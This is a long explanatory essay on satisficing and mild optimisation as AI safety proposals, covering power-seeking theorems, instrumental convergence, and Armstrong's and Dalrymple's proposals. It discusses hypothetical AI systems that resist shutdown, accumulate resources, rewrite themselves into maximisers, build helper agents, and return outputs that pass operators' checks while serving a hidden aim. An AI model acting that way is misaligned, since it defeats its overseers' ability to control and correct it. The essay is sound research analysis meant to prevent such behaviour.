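# Asking an AI for a good-enough output instead of the best one

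## What is the difference between asking for the best output and asking for a good-enough one?

An optimising system is a program that searches many possible outputs for ones that do well on some score. The outputs may be battery designs, delivery routes, software or plans of action. People usually ask such a system for the best output it can find. In AI safety, proposals known as satisficing, mild optimisation or soft optimisation replace that request with a weaker one, for any output that meets a stated standard. Their proponents worry that a very capable system seeking the highest possible score will find outputs that nobody would want to use, partly because very different goals favour the same means, such as resources and control (the thesis of instrumental convergence).

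The word "satisficing" comes from Herbert Simon, who used it in the 1950s to describe how people and firms choose when they cannot compare every alternative. In his 1978 Nobel lecture, Simon described a searcher who sets a standard for how good an option he should find and stops at the first one that meets it. Simon's searcher stops there because he cannot calculate which option is best, whereas the safety proposals apply the same rule to a system that might well be able to find a better one.

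*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) extends the idea to agents that act in many steps. The agent receives a target region instead of a reward to maximise, and computes a way of acting whose expected result falls inside it. The region has limits on every side, so overshooting also counts as a miss. The simpler case of a single output and a one-sided threshold is enough to show how asking for a good-enough output differs from asking for the best one.

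### The set-up

Let X be the set of all outputs the system could return, for instance every text up to a certain length. A score f assigns each output x a number f(x). Here the number is a cost, so lower is better; much of the literature works with a utility, which is the same number with its sign reversed. A best-output query is a request for the x with the lowest f(x) that the system can find. A threshold query comes with a number t, and is a request for any x that scores below t. The outputs that pass form the good-enough set:

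S = {x in X : f(x) < t}

The dangerous set D consists of the outputs in S that might cause serious harm if anyone used them. Outputs outside S can also be dangerous, but the operator discards them because they fail the threshold.

Suppose an operator wants a cheap home battery and defines f as the cost of storing one kilowatt-hour. S then contains every design cheaper than t. D might include a design that catches fire after two years, and another whose control software does something the operator never requested. Both designs are in S, because f measures only cost and neither fault makes the battery more expensive to manufacture.

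If S has any members, the best output in X is one of them. The threshold therefore rules out only poor outputs, and a system that answers a threshold query with the best output in X has complied with the query.

### What a threshold changes

Under a best-output query, only one output qualifies, or a few that tie. Under a threshold query, every output in S qualifies, so one still has to be chosen. Simon's rule picks the first one the search reaches. An operator could instead require a random draw or leave the choice to the system. The threshold t does not determine which method is used, and much of the argument over whether threshold queries are safe depends on the method.

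The two queries also differ in what an operator can verify afterwards. For example, the kissing number of a space is the largest number of spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. David Gregory raised the three-dimensional case with Isaac Newton in 1694. Newton thought the answer was 12, and Gregory suspected 13. Newton was right. Anyone can confirm that 12 spheres fit by checking one arrangement, but proving that 13 never fit requires ruling out every possible placement. Mathematicians know the exact kissing number only in dimensions 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 and 24, according to *Improved lower bounds for the kissing number in dimensions 49 to 61* (2026).

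For a fixed number of spheres, each sphere can be described by its direction from the centre, as a vector of length one. Two spheres avoid overlapping exactly when the inner product of their directions is at most 0.5. In the notation above, f is therefore the largest inner product among all the pairs, and the threshold is 0.5 (an exact tie passes here, since spheres may touch). In twelve dimensions, *Structure of kissing arrangements in R^12* (2026) presents an arrangement of 841 spheres. The paper's best attempt at 842 scored about 0.5009, which fails. A computer can confirm this by checking all 354,061 pairs, regardless of how the search produced the arrangement.

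No comparable computation shows that 841 is the most that will fit. The year before, *GigaEvo* (2025) used a search driven by language models to try to beat the record of 840 in the same dimension, and only matched it. A reader who took that failure as a sign that 840 was the maximum would have been proved wrong within months. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a similar system, raised the record in eleven dimensions from 592 to 593. Anyone can check that arrangement too, but *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports that its team had no framework for using AlphaEvolve to prove strong upper limits.

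It can be much harder to check that an output is the best than that it is good enough, though the check doesn't always require repeating the search. In the travelling salesman problem, the task is to find the shortest round trip through a set of points. The University of Waterloo's *Moats* states that solving it means knowing that no shorter tour exists. The largest instance that the university's *Optimal 85,900-Point Tour* lists as solved came from chip design at Bell Laboratories, and its shortest tour is 142,382,641 units long. A computer can check that a proposed tour is under 143 million units by adding up 85,900 distances. The computation that established the shortest tour took more than 136 years of processor time. Cook, Espinoza and colleagues (2008) thought this was too long for others to replicate easily, so they published a proof of optimality that a computer can check separately.

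Showing that an output is the best therefore requires either repeating the search or proving that no alternative is better. Such proofs depend on the problem having a lot of mathematical structure. It is hard to see what one would look like for a battery design, let alone for a plan of action.

The check is easy only when the operator can compute f from the output itself. Finding the cost of a battery design may require building the battery, and if f depends on a plan's effects on the world, the operator can only forecast f until someone carries out the plan. The check also covers only f, so a design from D passes as easily as any other.

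Finally, a threshold lets the system stop searching once it finds a member of S, because more searching cannot make the answer any more acceptable. A search for the best output has no such stopping point without a proof that no better output exists. For example, the twelve-dimensional work reached 841, but its authors believe that larger arrangements may follow if someone devotes enough computing resources to the search.

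This benefit depends on setting a threshold that the system can reach. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) studies a simple learner that tries options until their payoff reaches a satisfaction level, and finds that exploration never settles when the level is too high. Simon observed that people's aspirations fall in harsh conditions and rise in favorable ones, and an operator whose query returns nothing will feel the same pressure to relax the threshold t. Even a reachable threshold only removes one reason for the system to continue and doesn't force it to stop.

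### Counting in bits

It helps to have a number for how much a request demands. The usual one comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). Take the output found, count all the outputs at least as good as it, and divide the total number of outputs by that count. The base-2 logarithm of the result is the number of bits of optimisation:

bits(x) = log₂( |X| / |{y in X : f(y) ≤ f(x)}| )

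where the vertical bars stand for the size of a set. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of such measures, gives a small case: the second-best of eight outcomes has two outcomes at least as good as itself, and eight divided by two is four, which makes 2 bits. Each further bit halves the share of outputs that would do as well.

The same invented example will serve from here on:

| Set | Size | In ordinary numbers |
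|---|---|---|
| All possible outputs, X | 2^100 | about 1.3 million trillion trillion |
| Good-enough outputs, S | 2^60 | about 1.2 billion billion |
| Dangerous outputs within S, D | 2^20 | about 1 million |

An output that only just passes the threshold represents 100 − 60 = 40 bits of optimisation. If a single output has the best (lowest) score, finding it takes all 100 bits. A program guessing a billion outputs a second at random would need about 18 minutes on average to find an output in S, and about 40 trillion years to find the best one. So a threshold query can be far from trivial (here about one output in a trillion qualifies) and still require far less optimisation than a best-output query over the same X.

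In this example, about one in a trillion of the outputs in X are in S, and about one in a trillion of the outputs in S are dangerous (D). The two fractions are the same only for convenience. Nobody has measured these sizes for a real task, and one of the main points in dispute is whether D is anywhere near that small a fraction of S.

The measure has known weaknesses, which limit how much anyone should read into "40 bits". The figure depends on how one counts the possible outcomes. Doubling X by adding gibberish that never passes would turn 40 bits into 41 without changing the task, so the definition needs a prior estimate of how likely each outcome is when nothing is optimising for it. Yudkowsky states this dependence explicitly and concedes that nobody will be able to calculate an exact figure for the vast majority of real problems.

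The measure also uses only the ranking of outcomes. The second-best outcome gets the same number of bits whether it is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst. The 2023 review tries to fix this by weighing outcomes by their utility, but finds that the new measure collapses when one adds a terrible outcome that has no chance of happening.

The figure also doesn't measure effort. One commenter on the review imagines two buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Both are equally easy to press, but by this measure pressing the first involves enormously more optimisation. In the running example, the bits measure how rare an acceptable answer is among all the possible ones, not how much work the system does or how much harm the answer could do.

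### A wrong score, or a system with another aim

An operator can end up holding a member of D in two quite different ways.

The score may be wrong. In the battery case, f didn't account for fire, so a system that minimises f may produce a flammable design because leaving out fire protection saves money. The system has done what the operator requested, but the score was misspecified. Researchers call the task of avoiding this outer alignment.

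Even if the score is fine, the system may pursue some other aim. Suppose the operator corrects f to cover fire and every other fault the operator cares about in a battery. A misaligned system, one with an aim of its own, can still return a cheap, fireproof design that also furthers that aim, for instance through a component whose purpose no human reviewer understands. Inner alignment is the task of avoiding such a system.

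A fairly simple remedy for a wrong score, at least on paper, is to flatten the top of the ranking and add noise. Flattening means that every passing output counts as equally good, so h(x) is 0 if x passes the threshold and 1 if it fails. Each output also gets its own random number between 0 and 1, and the system is asked for the output with the lowest sum of the two. Every passing output has a sum below 1 and every failing output a sum of at least 1, so the chosen output is the member of S with the smallest random number, and all members of S are equally likely to be chosen. Pushing f below t, which is where the savings on fire protection would have come in, no longer improves an output's ranking. With the numbers above, the chance of landing in D is 2^20 divided by 2^60, or about one in a trillion.

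For this to work, the operator must set t at a level where f still reflects what people want, because if most of S is bad, an even draw from it will probably be bad too. The system must also actually carry out the request.

A misaligned system breaks the second condition. It receives the flattened score and the random numbers, ignores them, and returns whichever member of S suits its own aim. The operator can confirm that the answer passes the threshold, but can't easily check that it drew the smallest random number in S, because that is a claim to be the best of 2^60 candidates. The noise therefore constrains only a system that was already following instructions.

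Whether a large S is safer depends on the source of the risk. When the score is wrong and the system is faithful, a large S offers protection because ordinary outputs outnumber the extreme ones. But if the system has another aim, a large S gives it more passing answers to choose from. Asking for the best output does not remove that freedom. In theory, only one answer would qualify, but the operator can see only that the answer scores well, which a threshold check would also show. A remedy for a misaligned system has to narrow the choice in a way the operator can verify from the answer itself, as one proposal attempts to do with a randomly chosen hash function.

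## Why does asking for the best output favour power and resources?

An operator who asks an AI to minimise the cost of a home battery has not asked for anything related to survival or political influence. The argument that a search for the best output will tend to favour them anyway began with the example of a chess-playing robot.

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) describes a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. Its designers gave it no concern for its own survival, but it can't play chess once it is turned off. If it chooses actions by how much good chess they lead to, it therefore has a reason to stay on. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) extends the example to resources. The robot needs computing power to run its algorithms, and money would buy it chess books and tutors. Copies of itself in different places would also help, because losing any one copy would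 then matter less.

Omohundro calls these tendencies drives, meaning they will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. He doubts that designers can block them one at a time. In a talk on the paper, *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), he imagines a system that feels sick whenever it changes its own code. That system might build another one to run the improved computations.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom finds the word "drive" misleading. People have no drive to fill out tax returns, but most of them do it because failing to would get in the way of other things they want. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, holds that almost any final goal could accompany a high level of intelligence, including counting the grains of sand on one island. Knowing that a system is intelligent therefore reveals little about its goal. It may still reveal something about the means,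 because of instrumental convergence. The reasoning behind that thesis has four steps:

1. An agent ranks its options by how well each one achieves its final goal.
2. For most goals, an agent with more resources, a longer working life and less interference can achieve a slightly better result.
3. A maximiser takes the highest-ranked option.
4. It therefore takes an option that includes gathering resources and resisting interference, unless these cost more than they add by its own ranking.

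Bostrom says survival is useful only to an agent whose goal extends into the future, and that a program that can copy itself may have little reason to protect any particular copy. He thinks an agent has a more basic reason to keep its goals unchanged than to survive, since a successor with different goals would work towards something else. But an agent might still have reason to change its goals. For example, it might adopt a goal of keeping its promises so that others will trade with it.

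*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) retells an extreme example from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which an AI turns the whole planet into computers to get the best chance of proving a mathematical conjecture. The AI may correctly predict that people would object, but it ranks plans only by how likely they are to produce a proof, and leaving people any resources would make a proof slightly less likely.

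### A theorem about keeping options open

Omohundro and Bostrom argue informally, but Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) prove a version of their claim in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. The proof covers Markov decision processes, a standard model of an agent acting in steps. The model has a finite set of states, a set of actions, and probabilities for where each action leads. A reward function r gives each state a number. Higher is better, so reward works like a utility. A policy fixes an action for every state, and an optimal policy collects the most reward.

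The theorem compares reward functions that assign the same set of rewards to different states. For example, an agent might start with two options. It can shut down, which leaves it permanently in the state Off, or it can stay on and then choose one of three other permanent end states, A, B or C. The four end states have the rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3 in some order, so there are 24 possible reward functions. The agent in this example cares only about its average reward in the long run, so rewards collected on the way to an end state make no difference.

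| End state with reward 3 | Number of assignments | Optimal first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 6 | Shut down |
| A | 6 | Stay on |
| B | 6 | Stay on |
| C | 6 | Stay on |

Staying on is optimal in 18 of the 24 assignments, or three-quarters, even though it is worth nothing in itself. This is because it leaves three end states reachable instead of one, and the highest reward is equally likely to be at any of the four.

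The general theorem replaces end states with long-run outcomes, each of which records the share of time the agent eventually spends in each state. Let K and L be two sets of long-run outcomes that the agent can reach. K contains a copy of L if swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns every member of L into a member of K. The orbit of r is the set of all reward functions made by shuffling r's numbers among the states. Then for every reward function r:

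|{r′ in orbit(r) : K contains a best outcome and L does not}| ≥ |{r′ in orbit(r) : L contains a best outcome and K does not}|

The result requires that K and L share no states with any other long-run outcome that could be uniquely best. In the example, K is {A, B, C} and L is {Off}. The proof pairs up reward assignments. If an assignment makes Off the best end state, swapping the rewards of Off and A makes A the best. Each assignment that favours shutdown therefore has its own partner that favours staying on, so shutdown can be best in at most half of them.

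Off can also swap with B or C, so each such assignment has three partners instead of one. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, uses this kind of reasoning to raise the bound from a half to three-quarters in a similar small environment. With a million alternatives to shutdown, about one in a million assignments would favour it. The paper suggests that something similar may hold for dying immediately in the video game Pac-Man.

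Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as the reward an agent could expect to obtain from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average over r of [V*(s) − r(s)]

V*(s) is the most reward an agent can collect starting from s, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Subtracting r(s) removes the reward for the state the agent is already in, and the fraction in front turns the total into an average per step. Over the 24 assignments, Off has a power of 1.5, the average of the four rewards. The state reached by staying on has a power of 2.75, because the agent there gets 3 in three-quarters of cases and 2 in the other quarter.

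The optimal choice usually leads to more power in this sense, but the definitions don't guarantee it. The paper includes a small environment in which one route leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3, yet the route to greater power is optimal for only a third of reward functions.

Turner and colleagues' result rests on strong assumptions. The environment is finite, and the agent can see which state it is in and follows an optimal policy, which trained systems rarely do in complex environments. "Most" means most permutations of a reward function, with each counted equally, although designers try to choose good reward functions and some permutations are far more likely than others. Turner and colleagues acknowledge these limits and state that they have not proved that a superintelligent AI would seek power. Turner and Tadepalli later relaxed the requirement of optimality and found similar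 tendencies across many kinds of decision-making, including some that settle for a good-enough option.

### When the system only writes plans

The theorem also applies if an operator tries to avoid the problem by building a system that cannot act and only returns text. A policy is a plan that specifies what to do in every state, and its rank doesn't depend on whether the system that found it also carries it out.

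Suppose a battery company asks for the plan that will make home storage cheapest in ten years, and f is the forecast cost then. A plan that also secures the lithium supply, raises spare capital and makes the project hard for regulators to stop will probably lead to a slightly lower cost than the same plan without those steps. The best plan therefore includes them, and the company's staff carry them out. Protecting the project from cancellation takes the place of an AI protecting itself from shutdown. The power goes to the company, or to whoever the plan puts in charge, and the system itself may gain nothing.

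The staff can refuse a plan, but if f accurately forecasts what will happen once they receive it, any plan they would refuse gets a poor score. The search then favours plans whose steps look acceptable to the people reading them. This can happen even if the system has no aim of its own and no intention to deceive anyone.

The argument is much weaker when the operator can compute f from the output alone, because the score then doesn't depend on what happens in the world afterwards. In the kissing-number problem, for example, money and influence can't change an arrangement's score. A system able to act might still acquire more computers to search with, as in Minsky's example, but the arrangement it returned would contain no steps for anyone to carry out, and so none for gaining power or resources.

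### How much does the thesis predict?

Even if power is useful for most goals, an observer who knows nothing about an agent's goal may not be able to predict its choices. Tarsney (2025) examines this with decision trees in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* Each strategy in a tree gives the agent a lottery, a probability distribution over final outcomes. The agent maximises expected utility, and its utility function comes from a random draw that favours no outcome in advance. An agent has more power when it can choose from a larger set of lotteries.

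If one branch offers every lottery that another offers and some more, a random agent is more likely to take the first branch. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent is almost certain to do so. Tarsney suggests that, with some idealisation, money, energy and computing power can come close to expanding an agent's options in this way, because they help with almost anything. Survival usually does too, because a surviving agent could always choose to do nothing.

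But most real choices add some options and remove others, and then the thesis may predict very little. Tarsney's proof uses a pair of branches, which can be illustrated with four outcomes. On one branch, the agent eliminates an outcome of its choice and gets each of the other three with probability 1/3. On the other, it raises one outcome's probability to 1/2 and leaves the rest at 1/6 each. An agent that is happy with anything except one terrible outcome prefers to eliminate that outcome, which gives it an expected utility of 1 instead of 5/6. An agent that values only one outcome prefers to raise that outcome's probability, which gives it 1/2 instead of 1/3. No ranking of the two branches by power predicts both choices, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can avoid this problem without further information about the agent's goals.

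Tarsney also supplies much of the defenders' reply. An agent with absolute power could bring about any outcome with certainty, so no expected-utility maximiser would prefer any other position, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. The thesis is therefore more predictive for an agent with a realistic chance of overwhelming control than for one among many rivals, where seeking power is risky and closes off other options. Tarsney adds that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent system would be more than enough to worry about. This seems right, but much of the argument then depends on how much control such a system could realistically obtain, which can't be determined mathematically.

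### Does usefulness imply pursuit?

A different objection accepts that power is useful but denies that agents will therefore pursue it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates Bostrom's thesis into the claim that certain things would raise the chances of success for a wide range of goals and the claim that a wide range of agents are likely to pursue those things. Thorstad says money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. The argument for catastrophe needs a still stronger claim, that agents will pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity.

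Defenders can answer that the bank example depends on the agent having other values. Thorstad himself describes a kind of misalignment that would close the gap in the argument, in which an agent gives far too little weight to human disempowerment. A maximiser whose score omits disempowerment gives it no weight at all. A best-output query with a misspecified score ranks outputs in this way, so the objection has less force against such a query than against a claim about intelligent agents in general.

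Thorstad doubts that anyone will need to give advanced systems such crude scores. He discusses an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a system told to cure cancer as fast as possible induces tumours in everyone to speed up its trials. When Thorstad put the idea to GPT-4o, the model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Turner replies to this type of argument that a system may know what people want and still not act on it. A chatbot's answer to a direct question is also weak evidence about which plan a search would choose if it ranked plans only by speed. Still, the refusal suggests that future systems may not purely maximise whatever goal someone types in.

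Thorstad also raises three objections to the theorem itself. The first is that the theorem concerns avoiding shutdown, and an agent that stays on to save whales has kept its power without disempowering anyone. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at others' expense. Tarsney offers the best support for that step, noting that power is at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't defer to each other. How much disempowerment follows is still an open question.

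In his next objection, Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward assignments favour entering it, so designers could use it to keep agents from doing harm. If instead a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland's states are all much the same, then counting states is not a good guide to its behaviour.

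Defenders can reply that useful systems will have goals about the outside world. An agent seeking cheap batteries won't find them in Dreamland, so it has as much reason to avoid Dreamland as to avoid shutdown. This is a good answer, but it relies on Omohundro's original reasoning about what helps an agent achieve a goal, and it gives up the idea that counting permutations yields a probability.

The last of the three objections is that an agent acts on the values it has, and permutations of those values matter only if it could easily have had them. Someone who helps an old lady across the street could in principle have valued robbing her instead, but it isn't just luck that they don't. Turner and colleagues partly concede this, since designers do try to specify good rewards, but they reply that it may still be hard to find a reward function that avoids bad incentives. The theorem can't show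 how hard, because it doesn't model training.

The philosopher Nate Sharadin questions an earlier step in the argument, which concerns what it means for an action to promote a goal. He considers two accounts, on which an action promotes a goal by making it more probable or by fitting well with it, and argues that neither supports the alarming conclusion. For a best-output query, a defender can drop the word "promote", because the conclusion depends only on whether the output with the lowest f includes steps that gather power.

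### The premise that no gain is too small

If the rewards for the four end states were 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 and 1 instead of 0, 1, 2 and 3, every end state would be nearly as good as the best one. Staying on would still be optimal in 18 of the 24 assignments, although it would improve the reward by only 0.0125 on average across all 24. Making the differences a billion times smaller would leave the count at 18, because optimality depends only on which reward is highest.

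A drawback of staying on changes the count only if the reward function includes it. If staying on reduces the agent's reward by 0.015, it remains optimal in 12 of the 24 assignments. But if staying on harms people and the reward function omits that harm, the count stays at 18, however severe the harm is. Turner's dissertation quotes a warning from Dario Amodei and colleagues that such an agent might cause major disruption for "even a tiny advantage" at its task.

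The same premise appears in Tarsney's framework. Any expected-utility maximiser will accept a small enough risk of a worse outcome to reach a position that extends its options in every direction. Even an agent that is already almost certain to succeed can gain a little from more resources.

Resources and survival help with most goals, whatever the operator requests. Asking for the best output means that the agent will take any net improvement in its score, however small and however much it harms things the score omits. A person who wants a cheap battery would normally stop long before buying a lithium mine to save another cent.

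## Does a threshold remove the pull towards power?

If a maximiser takes every gain, however small, the obvious remedy is a goal that leaves nothing to gain once the job is done. *Mild optimization*, a reference article on the forum LessWrong, provides the usual test case, in which someone asks a powerful AI to paint one car pink and wants it to stop after that. A goal with that result is surprisingly hard to write down.

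### Capping the utility

Suppose the agent's utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. A second pink car adds no utility, but more paint or more power could still be useful to the agent, because no plan is certain to work. The agent ranks plans by expected utility, which here is the probability that at least one car ends up pink, so it prefers a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success to one with a 0.999 chance.

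The agent now has a reason to paint extra cars again, as insurance. If each car has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of turning out the wrong colour, painting two cuts the chance that both are wrong to one in a million, and painting three cuts the chance that all are wrong to one in a billion. Real failures wouldn't be independent, since a bad batch of paint would spoil every car at once, but then the agent gains by testing the paint or controlling the factory that makes it. In the worst case, the agent uses all the energy it can reach. *Mild optimization* gives a sufficient condition for this, which is that for every plan there is a better one that takes one more erg of energy (a ten-millionth of a joule).

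Bostrom makes a similar argument about checking in *Superintelligence* (2014). In his example, a programmer gives an AI the goal of making a million paperclips and expects it to stop there. But a reasonable AI never assigns exactly zero probability to having failed, so counting the paperclips again has a higher expected utility than halting. The AI keeps building equipment to serve a goal it has almost certainly achieved, which Bostrom calls infrastructure profusion. Choosing a smaller number doesn't help, and *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to the same chapter, makes the same argument with ten paperclips.

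Suppose the first count leaves a one-in-a-thousand chance of an error, and each recount finds nine-tenths of the errors that remain. After ten recounts the chance of an error is one in ten trillion, and an eleventh would still reduce it. If each recount reduced the agent's utility by a millionth of a unit, it would recount three times and stop. But the cap doesn't include this penalty, so someone has to add it to the utility function. Some participants in the reading group suggested fixed limits on energy and computing time instead. One of them added that Bostrom considers very similar limits and concludes that constraining the AI would still be extremely difficult.

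The cap does make an agent less willing to gamble. An agent that values every extra car would give up one certain pink car for a 50% chance of a million. With the cap, an agent that already has a plan with a 0.999 chance of success will reject any alternative that fails more than one time in a thousand. Seizing control usually provokes opposition, so the cap rules out most attempts by an AI that has many rivals. It rules out very little for an AI that could take control with almost no risk, which is also the situation in which Tarsney found instrumental convergence most predictive.

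### Accepting any plan that is likely enough to work

The next repair puts the threshold on the probability of success, so the agent may carry out any plan with a better than 0.95 chance of producing a pink car. In the corresponding threshold query, f(x) is the probability that plan x fails and t is 0.05, so S contains every plan with a less than 0.05 chance of failing.

A plan with a 0.999 chance of painting the car meets the threshold, and the agent gains nothing by raising the chance to 0.9999, so it no longer prefers more resources. But a plan that takes over every paint factory in the country to reach 0.99999999 also meets the threshold and is equally acceptable under the rule, which permits mild behaviour but doesn't require it.

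Another plan that may pass is for the agent to turn itself into a maximiser. The researcher Stuart Armstrong drew attention to this in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011). His satisficer values paperclips in proportion to their number and has a target of 9, so it is content once it is 90% sure of having made ten. Armstrong's argument rests on an inequality, where E stands for the expected value:

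E(U, if there is an agent maximising U) ≥ E(U, if there is an agent satisficing U)

A maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected U, so it does at least as well as a satisficer on that measure. If a satisficer has a strategy that reaches its target, it can therefore also reach the target by rewriting itself as a maximiser, which then carries out the strategy. Rewriting is easier when the strategy is complicated and the system can already improve its own code. Armstrong concludes that people should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers, unless programmers very carefully ban every form of this rewriting. He makes one exception, for cases where other agents specifically penalise maximisers. Such cases may be fairly common, since people who discovered the change would have good reason to switch the system off.

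The inequality shows that becoming a maximiser is acceptable to a satisficer. Despite the post's title, it doesn't show that the satisficer wants to become one, because a satisficer has no preference among plans that pass. Whether it picks this plan depends on how it searches. If it takes the first acceptable plan it finds, Armstrong's remark about ease matters a great deal. For a pink car, the ordinary plan is about as simple as a plan can be, so the agent will probably find it early. For a task that nobody knows how to do, "build something that will work it out" may be the shortest acceptable plan.

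A commenter called BruceyB described a case in which a satisficer can meet its target only by rewriting itself as a maximiser. Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips, is on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, which she can refuse and receive 10 instead. Sally knows that she would accept the 9, because 9 meets her target. Before the toss, she therefore expects half of 8 plus half of 9, or 8.5, which is below the target. If she rewrote herself as a maximiser, she would hold out for the 10 and expect exactly 9.

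The example, which Armstrong added to his post, depends on Sally choosing one move at a time. If she could commit to a whole strategy before the toss, she would plan to refuse the 9 and would not need to rewrite anything. Armstrong took this to mean that such a satisficer already behaves like a maximiser. Another commenter replied that it does so only when the target requires it, and can use its original tie-breaking rule whenever several strategies meet the target. The reply seems correct, since Sally could have stayed as she was with a target of 8.4. The example shows what happens when a threshold is close to the best that anyone could achieve.

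Another suggestion was that a satisficer should prefer to stay satisfied, and so should avoid risky changes to itself. Armstrong had tried to define an agent like this and couldn't make it work. If the agent must never let its expected utility fall below the threshold, it can blind itself or turn itself off as soon as it reaches the threshold. It then gets no new information that could lower its estimate.

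Several commenters wanted to move the limit inside the utility function, so that paperclips beyond the ninth are worth nothing. Armstrong answered that the resulting agent is a maximiser with a bounded utility, which brings back the recounting. But the change does fix a different fault. An agent with a threshold on its expected number of paperclips would accept a 10^-100 chance of making 10^101 paperclips, because the expected number is ten, even though it would almost certainly end up with none. If only the first nine count, the same gamble is worth practically nothing. The pink-car rule avoids this fault because its utility can't exceed 1, so an expected utility above 0.95 means the plan will probably work.

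One could also add more thresholds. A commenter argued that an agent with hundreds of requirements would find it hard to neglect everything else people care about, since the things people list tend to go together with the things they omit. Armstrong replied that several thresholds can be combined into one, so the agent is still a satisficer. That is true, but each requirement still removes some plans from S. However, requirements about results don't forbid an agent from meeting them all by building a maximiser.

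### Why the limit has to cover helpers as well

Even if the programmers prevent the agent from editing its own code, it could still build a separate maximiser, as Armstrong's commenters noted, and that helper might keep gathering resources after the car is pink. The helper could be dangerous even if it isn't a maximiser, since one commenter pointed out that a machine that makes paperclips and copies of itself could be extremely dangerous without any sophisticated goals.

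*Mild optimization* describes the underlying weakness by distinguishing reflective consistency from reflective stability. A way of choosing is reflectively consistent if an agent that uses it would approve of continuing to use it, and reflectively stable if the agent would also reject the alternatives. Satisficing is consistent but not stable, because a satisficer is content to build another satisficer but may be equally content to build a maximiser. A maximiser normally rejects a satisficing successor, because the successor would sometimes make decisions that the maximiser ranks as worse. A change from satisficing to maximising is therefore more likely than the reverse.

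The change can also happen in small steps. At many points in its reasoning, an agent could just as easily pick the highest-ranked option as a random good one. The car painter might write a short program to find the cheapest paint, and that program would be a small maximiser. The article therefore argues that a seemingly mild satisficer probably won't stay mild unless it uses only fixed, known procedures and builds nothing more complicated than a pocket calculator.

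Limiting the agent's own effort isn't enough either. A sufficiently intelligent person who wanted to avoid work might build an AI to do it, and an advanced system could do the same with very little effort. The limit would therefore have to cover the optimisation done by everything the agent sets in motion, and nobody has settled how to define such a limit. The article's best candidate for a more stable rule is the quantilizer, which picks at random from the better part of a base distribution and isn't indifferent between staying as it is and rewriting itself as a maximiser.

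Mild optimisation is therefore a separate property from satisficing. It also differs from low impact, which means achieving a goal with few side effects. A low-impact agent might search as hard as it could for ways to minimise its side effects. That search would tend to find any flaw in the measure of side effects, even a subtle one.

| Property | What it limits in the pink-car task | What can still go wrong |
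|---|---|---|
| Limited goal | How much success counts | The agent goes to extremes to be sure of one pink car |
| Low impact | Changes to everything except the car | The agent goes to extremes to cancel its side effects |
| Mild optimisation | How hard the agent searches and acts | An easy plan turns out to have enormous effects |

The article recommends using all three together, following the security principle that each part should be as safe as possible by itself and the others should still work if one fails. An agent with all three properties seems more likely to "just paint the damn car pink and then stop".

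### A specification that combines several limits

David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has proposed a more complete set of limits. His *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023) sets them out in explaining how a research plan called Safeguarded AI would deal with each problem. In the plan, a powerful system searches for solutions inside a secure computer. It may release one only with a proof, which separate software can check, that the solution meets a formal specification. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) organises its survey of open problems around Dalrymple's list.

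Dalrymple doesn't try to stop the system from maximising. He wants a task so limited that the system can feasibly find a plan with the highest possible score. This sidesteps much of Armstrong's difficulty, because a satisficer that might become a maximiser is no longer involved. All the protection then has to come from the score. Dalrymple describes the score in words, but its main parts fit roughly into one line, where higher is better and λ is a number that sets the weight of the penalty:

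score(x) = min(probability that x succeeds, 0.98) − λ × (worst-case divergence from the status quo)

Each part closes a gap in the earlier attempts.

A performance measure can have limits at both ends. It might simply score success as 1 and failure as 0, as with the pink car. The upper limit rules out tiny chances of enormous success. Without a lower limit, the system might accept almost any harm to avoid a small chance of an unboundedly bad result.

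If a measure covers only the final state, a pink car in the driveway scores the same whether the system painted it, stole it or threatened a painter. Dalrymple warns that under such a measure the ends may always justify the means. A measure that covers everything the system does along the way can count theft as failure, but it catches only the methods that someone has described in the specification.

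Dalrymple suggests capping the probability at a figure such as 98%. Probabilities of 0.999 and 0.9999 then both count as 0.98, so more recounting and paint factories add nothing to the score. The 0.95 rule has the same effect, and neither rule distinguishes between the plans that pass.

**A penalty for divergence.** The easiest acceptable plan to find may still involve far too much power. The score therefore falls as the world departs from the status quo, which Dalrymple defines as the course of events in which no powerful AI system takes any action. Some invented numbers show the effect when λ is 1:

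| Plan | Chance of success | Passes the 0.95 rule? | Divergence | Score with cap and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paint the car once | 0.999 | Yes | 0.001 | 0.979 |
| Paint several cars and keep inspecting them | 0.9999 | Yes | 0.01 | 0.970 |
| Take over the region's paint factories | 0.99999 | Yes | 0.5 | 0.480 |

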